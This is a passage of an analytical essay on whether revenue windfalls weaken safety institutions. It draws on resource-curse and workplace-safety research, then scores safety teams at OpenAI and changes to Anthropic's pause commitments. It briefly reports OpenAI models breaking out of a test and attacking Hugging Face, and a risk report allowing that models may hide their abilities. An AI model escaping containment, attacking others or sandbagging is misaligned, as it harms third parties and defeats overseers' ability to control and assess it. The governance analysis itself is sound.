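In the models so far, one person controls the money. Lane and Tornell (1999), in *The Voracity Effect*, consider a country where several powerful groups can draw on the same public funds and the law is too weak to restrain them. These groups might be provinces, ministries or industries that can demand subsidies. If one group holds back, the others may take the money before next year.

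When a windfall arrives, each group expects the others to ask for more, so it asks for more too. Lane and Tornell show that the groups' combined demands can grow by more than the windfall itself, which slows the country's growth. If a boom adds 10 to the common funds and the groups take out an extra 12, the country has less left to invest than it would have without the boom. The effect is weaker when power is less concentrated.

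The funds would still run down if every group published exactly what it took, so an auditor would be little help. A binding limit on what each group may draw would address the cause more directly.

Robinson and colleagues object that models of this kind leave out politicians, whom interest groups often control less than the theory implies. They cite a study of Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah, who made the lobbies dependent on him. They also object that these models tend to predict harm from every boom, although Norway and Botswana benefited from their resources. Lane and Tornell partly avoid this second objection by limiting their argument to countries with weak legal and political institutions.

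### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Evidence from towns can't show whether oil changes a whole system of government. Many studies found that oil-rich autocracies were less likely to become democracies, but most covered only a few decades, and oil states may have differed from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following countries over much longer periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their estimates suggested that resources had made them more democratic.

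Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. But they argued that most of those years provide little evidence either way. No country produced more than $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and as late as 1949 only four did. A handful of Western companies also kept most of the profit from oil produced in poorer countries. Governments gained control of that profit mainly in the 1970s, when they nationalized oil companies or forced them to accept new contracts.

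From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with much oil. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for counting as an oil producer from $100 to $500 per person, the ratio rose to about five.

They also criticized how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries. Most of these countries had become more democratic over time, and Haber and Menaldo concluded that resources had harmed at most eight of them. But countries without oil had moved towards democracy faster. To judge whether oil held a country back, we need to know how democratic it would have become without oil, and countries that lack oil are the best available guide.

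Andersen and Ross make the stronger case about the period since 1980. They had a historical reason for dividing the data in two, and any break between 1982 and 1990 gave the same result, so the pattern is less likely to be a chance product of dividing the data after the fact. Their explanation is harder to confirm, because much else changed in world politics around the same time. Bhavnani and colleagues note that other scholars find the effect mainly in the Middle East.

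Even if Andersen and Ross are right, they have shown only that oil helped to prevent new checks on autocrats, not that it destroyed checks that already worked. The evidence on established democracies is much more mixed, and some researchers find that oil made them more stable.

### Why the same money does less harm in some places

The strength of a country's institutions before the money arrives may explain many of these disagreements. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik reanalysed the growth data Sachs and Warner had used, but let the effect of resources vary with the quality of institutions. As Robinson and colleagues report, resources were associated with faster growth where institutions were good and slower growth where they were bad. The pattern was stronger for minerals than for resources in general.

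That finding concerns growth, and measuring resources as a share of the economy can mislead, because bad government can raise that share by shrinking everything else. In the Congo under Mobutu Sese Seko, for example, almost everything except mining and subsistence farming collapsed, which made the country look more dependent on resources. Some of the apparent harm from resources in badly governed countries may therefore have come from the bad government itself.

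Bhavnani and colleagues avoid this problem by studying Brazilian mayors, who cannot control how much they get in offshore oil royalties. They followed 939 coastal municipalities through four elections from 2000 to 2012. They measured institutional strength by local taxes as a share of the local economy in 2000, before most of the royalties arrived. A one-standard-deviation rise in royalties raised a mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points where that tax share was one standard deviation below average, but had no detectable effect where it was one standard deviation above average.

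In the weaker towns, the royalties also led to more municipal employees and administrative spending. They affected health and education spending no differently there than in stronger towns, so better services probably don't explain why the mayors did well. The results for campaign spending showed a similar pattern but were too imprecise to be sure of.

It is less clear which institutions protected the stronger towns. Tax collection is an indirect measure of whether anyone can restrain a mayor. Residents who pay more tax may also watch the budget more closely, as Karl's theory would suggest, and their attention may have protected the towns, rather than a council or an auditor. Bhavnani and colleagues also counted the local councils that oversee schools, security and planning, and found a similar pattern. However, the council data begin after royalties had started to flow, so the money could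 have influenced which towns had councils.

*Oil Windfalls and Public Labor Market in the Brazilian Municipalities* (Carnicelli and Postali, 2014) found that oil revenue generally led local governments to hire more staff, but had no significant effect on hiring in the state of Rio de Janeiro, where the audit court had set more detailed rules. Those rules may have acted as a safeguard, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the state could differ from the rest of Brazil in other ways.

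Norway is the usual example of a country where an oil windfall did not weaken the checks on government. Karl argued that before the oil money arrived, Norway already had a capable civil service, settled procedures for resolving disputes and enough wealth to do without a rush of new spending. Norway later became known for saving its oil income in a fund, but on Karl's account the institutions that could run such a fund came first.

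*The "Resource Curse"* (Clase, 2026) describes a recent model meant to explain why countries that start out differently can end up so far apart. Nusrat Molla, Simon Levin and Elke Weber developed it at Princeton, combining the crowding out of other industries with the weakening of public institutions. In the model, a region ends up with either a varied economy and strong institutions or weak institutions and little industry besides extraction.

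The two outcomes arise from a feedback loop. Extraction weakens institutions, and weaker institutions let more of the money leak away before it reaches schools and infrastructure. Other industries then struggle to grow, which makes the region more dependent on extraction and weakens its institutions further. Regions that begin with an educated population and strong social ties are much more likely to avoid this trap. But a temporary shock, such as a fall in commodity prices, can push a healthy region into it, and the region may stay there after prices recover.

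Molla and colleagues assumed in their model, based on earlier research, that institutions weaken, so their results are not independent evidence that this happens. The model does give a reason to strengthen institutions early. If the loop works as they describe, restoring a failed check takes much more effort than maintaining it. But they find that heavy investment in education, infrastructure and communities can get a region out of the loop.

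### What could carry over to a company

Of these mechanisms, the one that carries over most easily to an AI company is that problems are harder to see in a large budget. A board that judges managers by sales and products is in much the same position as the voters in Brollo's model. A careless release that cost Anthropic $100 million would have taken about 7% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.6% in the same quarter of 2026, so the managers responsible would find the later loss easier to explain away. An outside evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities doesn't rely on sales figures, so revenue growth should not weaken that check in the same way.

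The oil towns' accounts showed more spending on schools, roads and housing, but anyone who read only the accounts would have overestimated what the money achieved. A lab could likewise report spending more on safety every year while its tests become no more thorough. It would be better to count completed tests, or releases that the safety team delayed, as Caselli and Michaels counted classrooms.

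The voracity effect could occur if product, research and safety teams all draw on the same computing power and nobody can enforce how it is divided. A team that expects its rivals to ask for more has reason to ask early and exaggerate its needs. But most companies have a chief executive who can settle such disputes, while the country in Lane and Tornell's model has no such authority. In a lab with a strong chief executive, the safety researchers' share would depend more on that person's priorities than on competition with other teams.

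Patronage is a weaker parallel because employees don't usually elect their chief executive, and a company that hires thousands of people may need them for the work. The Brazilian evidence concerns votes, so it can't show whether valuable shares make staff less willing to ask for a delay.

Towns and AI companies differ most in what counts as misuse. A mayor who steals breaks the law, and an auditor can identify the missing money. A chief executive who moves staff from safety testing to a new product has usually done nothing illegal and may believe that the tests were excessive. In the equation for the town, r is money that plainly should have gone to the public, but an AI company has no equivalent unless someone has already set out how much safety work it owes. A published safety framework can provide part of that standard, but the company can often rewrite the framework.

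Companies also answer to courts and regulators they don't control, which could make a windfall less harmful than it is in a badly governed state.

The role of earlier institutions is harder to test in labs than in towns. Bhavnani and colleagues could use tax records from before most of the oil money arrived. Many of the labs' safety institutions are only a few years old and developed as revenue grew, so a fair test has to rely on rules and powers that were in place before sales rose sharply. If we judged a lab's institutions by their condition afterwards, we might mistake damage from the windfall for a weakness that already existed.

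Researchers can study windfalls at AI companies now, even though the record is short. The effects on democracy took decades to show up in national data, but Brazilian auditors found more corruption within a mayor's four-year term. Researchers do need a comparison, because improvement over time doesn't rule out harm from a windfall. Most oil states became more democratic after the 1970s but still fell behind countries without oil. Similarly, a lab could add evaluators and publish more test results every year, but still add less than it would have without the money.

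## What booms do to safety inside firms

A frontier AI lab has more in common with an ordinary company than with an oil state or a Brazilian town. Economists have studied how money affects safety in mines, factories, airlines and power stations, mostly by counting injuries and accidents. Some of their findings seem to conflict. Injury rates rise when the economy booms and most firms are doing well, but individual firms tend to have fewer injuries when they are profitable and more when they are short of cash.

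### Why a higher price can raise or lower accidents

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, reconcile these findings with a model of a firm that cannot influence the price of what it sells. The firm chooses how much to produce and how much safety equipment to rent, and tries to make this sum as large as possible:

p × q − κ × A(q, T, E) − R × E

Here p is the price, q is output, A is the number of accidents, T is safety training and E is equipment. Each accident costs the firm κ, through insurance premiums, bad publicity and the higher wages people want for dangerous work. Each unit of equipment costs R to rent.

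Accidents rise with output, and they rise faster as output grows, because a firm that wants to produce more has to use riskier methods or work in riskier places, as when a mine digs deeper. Training and equipment both prevent accidents, but equipment costs money, while training takes workers away from production, so the firm trains less when it produces more.

Suppose the price of a firm's output doubles. An hour of training that used to cost $1,000 in lost output now costs $2,000, though it prevents no more accidents than before. The firm trains less and produces more, and both changes lead to more accidents (the opportunity-cost effect). But the firm's finances also improve, so equipment becomes cheaper to finance. The firm rents more of it, which prevents some accidents (the financing effect). The theory alone doesn't establish which effect is larger.

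If the firm receives cash while the price of its product stays the same, the opportunity-cost effect disappears. An hour of training costs no more than before, the firm can more easily afford equipment, and accidents should fall.

### The test on metal mines

Charles and colleagues tested the model on American mines that produced 16 commodities, including gold, copper and uranium, using quarterly prices from 1983 to 2015. Metal mines suit this test because world markets set the price and no single mine can affect it. After the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium to raise hard currency, and the price fell for reasons unrelated to how American mines treated their workers. Mines must also report injuries and hours worked to a federal agency every quarter, and the agency's inspectors visit them regularly.

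The researchers compared each mine with itself a year earlier to estimate how it changed after the price of its commodity moved. The last column below extends their estimates to a doubled price, assuming the same relation holds for so large a change. For the injury rate, the calculation is 2 to the power 0.15, or about 1.11.

| Outcome | Effect of a 1% price rise | Implied effect of a doubled price |
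|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | up 0.23% | up 17% |
| Hours worked | up 0.33% | up 26% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | up 0.15% | up 11% |
| Safety violations | up 0.13% | up 9% |
| Violations involving high negligence | up 0.05% | up 4% |

The opportunity-cost effect was therefore the stronger one in these mines. The injury rate is adjusted for hours worked, so longer hours alone don't explain the rise. Severe injuries, which workers are more likely to report, also increased. Newcomers explain only part of the rise. Injuries increased about three times as fast among people who had been at the mine for less than six months, but they also increased among longer-serving workers.

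The violations are closer to what we want to know about AI labs, because they concern whether managers followed the rules. Inspectors record high negligence when a mine's operator was in a position to know about a danger and had no mitigating circumstances. These violations rose less than violations in general, so much of the decline may have been ordinary neglect by people in a hurry. (Another passage in the paper gives the increase as 6%, which is probably a slip.)

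The harm also seems to have passed quickly. When Charles and colleagues controlled for the latest price, prices from more than a year earlier had almost no effect on injuries. Miners were in more danger during a boom, but the mines did not become permanently less safe, so this lapse does not count as erosion, which has to be lasting.

Other evidence from mining confirms that greater safety can come at the expense of output. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) studied coal mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state, which made any further accident more costly for them. In the second year after the disaster, their accident rates were 18% to 80% lower and their productivity was 11% lower. By the usual estimates of what lives and injuries cost, the lost output was worth about two and a half times as much as the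 added safety. Skipping a precaution during a boom is therefore not always a bad decision, even for society as a whole.

### Why the mining figures don't transfer to a lab

Applying the same formula to Anthropic's twelvefold revenue growth would give a meaningless result, 45% more of whatever the lab's equivalent of an injury is. Charles and colleagues measured the effect of price alone, whereas revenue also depends on how much a company sells. They also relied on short-term price movements, most of them far smaller than a twelvefold rise.

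Mine injuries are also common enough to count, with nearly two a quarter at the average mine in the study. The disasters that AI labs test for, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, may be very rare, so nobody has a baseline rate to which a similar increase could be applied. To raise output, a mine has to dig into less stable ground, but a lab can sell more of a model it has already tested. For a lab, the greater danger may come from rushing out the next model.

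Another difference could make labs less careful than mining companies, which bear some of the cost of an injury through wages and insurance. If a lab's AI caused a disaster, most of the victims might have no connection to the lab, so κ could be much smaller than the damage. In the model, at any given price, a firm with a low κ produces more and buys less safety equipment.

### Evidence that cash makes firms safer

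Many mining companies own several mines that produce different metals, and Charles and colleagues used this to separate the effect of extra cash from the effect of higher demand. Suppose a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine. If the price of silver rises, the company can spend some of the extra profit on equipment at the gold mine, where an hour of work is worth no more than before.

When the average price of the metals from a mine's sister mines (others owned by the same company) rose by 1%, the mine's injury rate fell by 0.021%. The result was similar when the researchers counted only sister mines in other counties, which were less likely to share workers with the mine. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't mine had no effect. In the same group of mines, a 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal increased injuries by 0.118%. The researchers didn't know how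 much of the extra profit reached each mine, so we can't conclude that demand affects injuries five or six times as much as cash does.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found the financing effect in a wider range of industries. They matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts, and looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had:

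- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. Injuries fell at firms with foreign profits, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, injuries rose at firms that had a lot of debt falling due.
- When the price of oil rose, injuries fell at workplaces outside the oil business whose owners also produced oil.

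The estimates imply that a firm's injury rate falls by about 8% to 12% when its cash flow rises by one standard deviation. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 19 exposed firms, and in the credit test the two groups were already following different trends before the crisis. But the same flaw is unlikely to explain all three results, because a firm's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others.

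Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut when money is short, because its benefits come slowly and are hard to prove to investors. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Lenders can add to this pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control over them.

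Cash holdings had a less clear effect than changes in cash flow. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the relation disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Firms with more cash may simply be better run. The tax holiday and the oil price had a stronger effect on firms with more debt, as we would expect if cash helps mainly by removing a shortage.

Rose (1990) found a similar limit among airlines in *Profitability and Product Quality*, which followed 35 American carriers from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation), its accident rate the following year was about 7.4% lower. The relation was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it didn't arise just because good managers were better at both profits and safety. But the relation was clearest for smaller carriers,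 and the largest ones showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money, or that regulators may have watched them more closely.

In the mining study, a 1% price rise increased injuries by about 0.16% at mines whose owners had other mines, but by 0.07% at mines that stood alone. The difference is only borderline significant, but it is consistent with the airline results. It suggests that higher prices tempt both rich and poor firms to hurry production, but that the extra cash offsets less of the resulting danger at rich firms, which need it less.

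### When an accident stops the sales

A high price can also make a firm more careful if an accident would shut down production. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that still had regulated prices and found that the sales had improved safety. The reactors that were sold had fewer fires and fewer unplanned changes in power, even though they produced more electricity.

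Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they regarded as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller improvement. The improvement was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Neither analysis found that competition had made the plants more dangerous.

Hausman attributes the result to the cost of an outage. A reactor is very expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner makes a large profit on each hour of electricity and loses that profit if a malfunction closes the plant. In the mining model, this would mean that κ rises with the price instead of staying fixed, so a boom makes safety more valuable as well as more costly.

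This depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. It is also weak evidence about the worst disasters, which are too rare to measure and for which an owner's liability is limited. Hausman adds that an owner may skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, because there are few future profits to protect. For an AI lab, much depends on whether a failed test or serious incident would stop sales. If customers can keep using the model while the lab investigates, higher revenue gives managers much less reason to be careful than it would if sales stopped.

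### Pressure to meet a target

Firms may take the most risks when they are close to a financial target. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider. Firms in the first group also had heavier workloads and made unusually large cuts in spending that managers could postpone.

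Managers have a strong reason to avoid missing an earnings forecast, even narrowly. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post about the research, gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell by 22% when its results for the end of 2004 were one cent below the forecast. The comparison can't prove that the earnings target caused the injuries, but the association remained when the researchers controlled for other features of the firms.

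Airlines show a similar pattern. According to BYU News, a study by Madsen of 133 American carriers from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. This complicates Rose's finding that more profitable airlines are safer, since some of Madsen's safest airlines were doing badly. If Madsen is right, a small improvement that brings a struggling company within reach of its target could make it less safe.

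A stock market listing exposes a company to these targets, as it has done to Anthropic since November 2026, but it also brings questions from outside analysts. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms with more analyst coverage, and the association was stronger where internal governance was weak. Managers at firms with more coverage were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts could therefore push a lab to hurry while making it harder to hide the consequences. But they would need to know what to ask, and a test of a model's dangerous abilities is much harder to understand than an injury count.

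### What managers do with money they didn't expect

Even if cash makes safety easier to afford, managers may prefer to spend it on something else. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than their good projects need tend to spend the surplus, which he called "free cash flow", on expanding the company instead of returning it to shareholders. A bigger firm gives its managers more power, and keeping the money makes them less dependent on investors. On this view debt can be useful, because a company that owes interest has less money to waste.

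Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, tested the idea on 11 companies that had won or settled lawsuits. The lawsuits mostly concerned past events or products the companies no longer made, so the awards gave them cash without improving their business prospects. After tax and legal fees, the median award was worth 22% of the company's assets.

These companies also had poor prospects, so managers acting for their shareholders should have paid out most of the money. The median company didn't raise its dividend. Most companies borrowed more, and many bought other businesses, some of which had nothing to do with their own. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection firm. Some of the acquisitions failed within a few years. The median company ended up worth $31 million less than it would have been if it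 had put its investment money in an account paying 10% a year.

Over the next three years, the top three executives received extra cash pay equal to 16% of the median award, although lawyers had won the cases. More importantly for AI labs, several companies bought out shareholders who were powerful enough to challenge their managers. Berkey Photo's largest shareholder owned 16% and planned to raise its stake to 45%, but Berkey bought it out at more than the market price. At Howell, the chief executive's stake rose from 30% to 53% while the firm bought out other large shareholders.

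This is the closest that research on firms comes to showing a windfall weakening a check on managers, rather than increasing accidents. The sample was very small, and the companies were unlike today's labs. Most of them had few good ways to invest, whereas Anthropic had so much demand that it paid extra for short-term computing power, so its managers have less reason to spend money on unrelated investments such as oil wells. But managers can want to stay independent even when their company has good prospects, and a lab with plenty of cash has less need to satisfy any particular investor.

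### What to expect at an AI lab

These studies predict that a surge in demand will endanger safety work at a lab, while extra cash without such a surge may help it. The danger should be greatest for work that needs the same engineers, computing power or time as the product, just as training miners competes with digging. Testing a new model before its release is one example. Safety measures that a lab can buy, such as better building security, should become more common. A lab could therefore spend more on safety and still cut its tests short.

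Anthropic already has plenty of cash, so another billion should help safety less than it would at a poorer company. Even a rich lab may struggle to buy what its safety researchers need if computing power is scarce and experienced staff are hard to find. Meanwhile, as the product becomes more valuable, a delay means losing more revenue. Unless accidents threaten sales, as they do at a nuclear plant, this opportunity cost should outweigh the benefit of extra cash.

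OpenAI has instead lost money and brought in less revenue than it planned. The evidence on credit and debt suggests that it might cut safety spending to save money, even though each hour of testing costs it less in lost sales when growth is slower.

Researchers could try to separate the two effects by comparing what a lab does after raising capital with what it does after a jump in sales, but the two events often come together because investors pay more for a company whose sales are rising. Timing may be more informative. If labs behave like the mines, they will cut corners when demand surges, and safety will recover within about a year of demand levelling off. If a lab used the rush to change its rules or abolish a safety team's right to delay a release, the effect would last longer than any that Charles and colleagues found in the mines.

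## Checking whether safety teams and safety rules have weakened

Weakened safety institutions are harder to detect at an AI lab than at a mine, where neglecting safety during a boom leads to more reported injuries. At a lab, the only public evidence may be a new organization chart and a revised document, and people disagree about how to interpret them. Settling the scoring method before looking at any lab helps keep people from counting only the changes that suit their theory.

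### How to score a lab

1. Choose a baseline date before the surge in revenue.
2. List the safety institutions the lab had on that date, and any it has added since.
3. Score each one, then and now, from 0 to 2 on independence, resources, authority and visibility.
4. For every loss, look for a replacement and score that as well.
5. Write down where the evidence came from and whether anyone disputes it.

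| Quality | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Answers to someone outside the company's management | Answers to top managers, but not to those who run the product | Answers to the manager whose product it checks |
| Resources | Can finish its tests on every new model | Can finish them on most models | Regularly runs out of staff, time or computing power |
| Authority | Can stop a release or a training run, or a written rule does so | Managers must answer its objections before they go ahead | Can only give advice |
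| Visibility | Publishes its reasoning in detail and discloses what it withholds | Publishes a summary | Publishes nothing |

These cut-offs are a proposal, and others would also work as long as the same ones apply at both dates. Entering "unknown" is better than guessing when evidence is missing.

Suppose a lab closes a ten-person testing team and moves all ten people into its product groups. If they run the same tests with the same computing power and can still delay a release, the lab has only reorganized. But if they now answer to the managers of the products they test, they are no longer independent, and the lab has weakened its check on those products without cutting any jobs.

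Higher metal prices had almost no effect on mine injuries after a year, so it is sensible to wait a year before counting a loss in safety teams or rules as erosion.

### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has no clean baseline because it was already selling ChatGPT subscriptions in early 2023, and the first convenient description of its safety teams comes from the end of that year. The Information reported then that OpenAI had given up looking for a new head of trust and safety and had replaced the division with three teams (techyes, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups*, 2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment studied how to keep AI systems that surpass humans in line with human aims, and Preparedness assessed the dangers of new models.

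OpenAI has since closed or rearranged several teams, including two that were not among those three.

| Team | What happened | Where the people or the work went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Closed in May 2024 | Other research teams | Probably weakened |
| AGI Readiness | Closed in October 2024 | Other teams | Unknown |
| Mission Alignment | Closed in February 2026 | Other roles in the company | No net change since 2023 |
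| Preparedness | Disputed since August 2026 | Separate leaders for each kind of danger | Reorganized, possibly weakened |

The case for a real loss is strongest for the Superalignment team, which OpenAI closed after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the team reportedly never received the fifth of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI continued this kind of research, but no longer in a team with its own leaders and claim on computing power.

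The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AI that matches people at most work. The team disbanded when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Because it was an advisory team with no power over releases, its score depends on whether someone else now gives executives the same advice and whether they consider it.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had only six or seven members, and moved them to other jobs, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The team's former head, Josh Achiam, became "Chief Futurist", to study how the world will change in response to AI. OpenAI had set the team up around September 2024, after the end-of-2023 baseline, so closing it reversed a later gain and left OpenAI no worse off than at the baseline. Counting closures without checking when each team began would record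 this as a loss.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

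The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest:

- Senior staff now lead the work on separate dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- The work itself has continued, and nobody appears to have lost a job.
- They disagree about whether Preparedness still exists as a team.

OpenAI added that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Before the denial, Constantin had concluded that no single team still had an overview of these risks. If OpenAI's description is right, one person still has that overview. But a head of safety has many other duties, and may not be able to do the work of a team dedicated to comparing these dangers and judging them together.

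The work had also begun to spread across several teams long before July 2026. OpenAI moved the first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to another job in 2024. After a later head stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson said that several teams already shared the work and that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, changed its leader every year. The reported closure may therefore have finished a process that began more than a year earlier.

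What the team's former members can do matters more than whether the team kept its name. To judge whether the reorganization weakened safety, we would need to know whether the leaders of the separate areas can still hold up a release, and whether Jain can overrule the people responsible for launching products. Public statements from both sides don't settle this. Even if the reorganization did weaken safety, a windfall is unlikely to be the cause, because OpenAI's revenue was falling short of its plans at the time. According to the Financial Times, the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

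### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to score because the company keeps the old versions online. It published the first version in September 2023 and has revised the policy eight times. According to Anthropic, version 3.4, from July 2026, was still in force at the start of December. June 2025, when version 2.2 was in force, is a reasonable baseline because the twelvefold rise in quarterly revenue came later.

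The biggest change is in when Anthropic has to pause. In version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to make them safe. The table compares that promise with versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (2026).

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | A model comes close to a danger level whose safeguards are not ready | A model needs stronger safeguards that are not ready, and stopgaps do not give the same protection | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead, or all its rivals at that level are demonstrably safer |
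| What it must then do | Pause training until the safeguards are in place | Withdraw the model or delete it, and pause training of any model as strong | Delay development and release until it has a strong safety argument or has caught up with its rivals |
| What careless rivals change | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | Anthropic no longer has a duty to delay |

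Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can replace its whole research staff, but the company cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. A rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have required it to stop. So would version 2.2, unless Anthropic used a footnote that let it lower its standards when a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has no duty to stop, because it has no clear lead and not all its rivals are safe. It has said only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases.

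The label "highly capable" also sets a high bar. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026. In July it explained that steady progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend is likely to continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a sudden acceleration.

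### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Version 3.0 made the change in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic couldn't argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

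These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful lab stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the strongest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

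Critics think Anthropic gave up its most important promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any lab's safety promises as worthless. He found the Wall Street Journal's account, that Anthropic cut back its commitments because of competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong.

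Whether Anthropic has weakened its safety rules depends largely on how firm a promise the original pause was. Anthropic has always called the policy a living document, and version 1.0 contained a procedure for changing it. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, describes the original pause as a commitment. Anthropic's own *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, described the pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

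In Version 1.0, Anthropic also said that it expected to loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and that it would do so only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition between companies is far less serious than that. Anthropic followed its procedure for making changes, but the critics are right that Version 1.0 had led readers not to expect a change like this one.

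In return, Anthropic took on a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on ways the company's analysis could be wrong, including the possibility that its models are better at hiding their abilities than it believes. Outsiders must review a report in some circumstances, and Anthropic's board and trust must approve if the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to its rivals.

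Anthropic also publishes safety goals and reports whether it meets them. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October 2026, almost three months early. The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one would not stop a release.

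| Quality | June 2025 | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 | Top managers still make most decisions, though the trust can now request an outside review |
| Resources | Unknown | Unknown | A score would need staff and computing figures for both dates |
| Authority | 2 | 1 | A rule that required a pause now mostly requires an explanation |
| Visibility | 1 | 2 | Anthropic publishes fuller reports and discloses when it has removed something |

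The known scores total 4 at both dates even though Anthropic's framework has weakened on authority, so the scores shouldn't be added up. Publishing more about a danger is valuable, but it can't replace a rule that stops the company from creating it. Nothing equivalent has yet replaced the authority the framework lost. If that is still true in February 2027, a year after the rewrite, it will count as erosion.

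### How the changes line up with the money

When Anthropic rewrote the policy, its quarterly revenue had more than tripled since the third quarter of 2025 and was about to more than triple again. That fits the idea that a windfall weakens safety rules, but some of the loosening began earlier. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to work out the tests for each new danger level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude skilled insiders with access to its models, arguing that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. The policy also had the footnote about rivals by then.

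In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. By version 2.2, the governance section only required the company to prepare and rehearse procedures for a pause, and version 3.4 contains no promise about finances. The old promise would be much harder to keep now that Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, but Anthropic dropped it before most of the money arrived.

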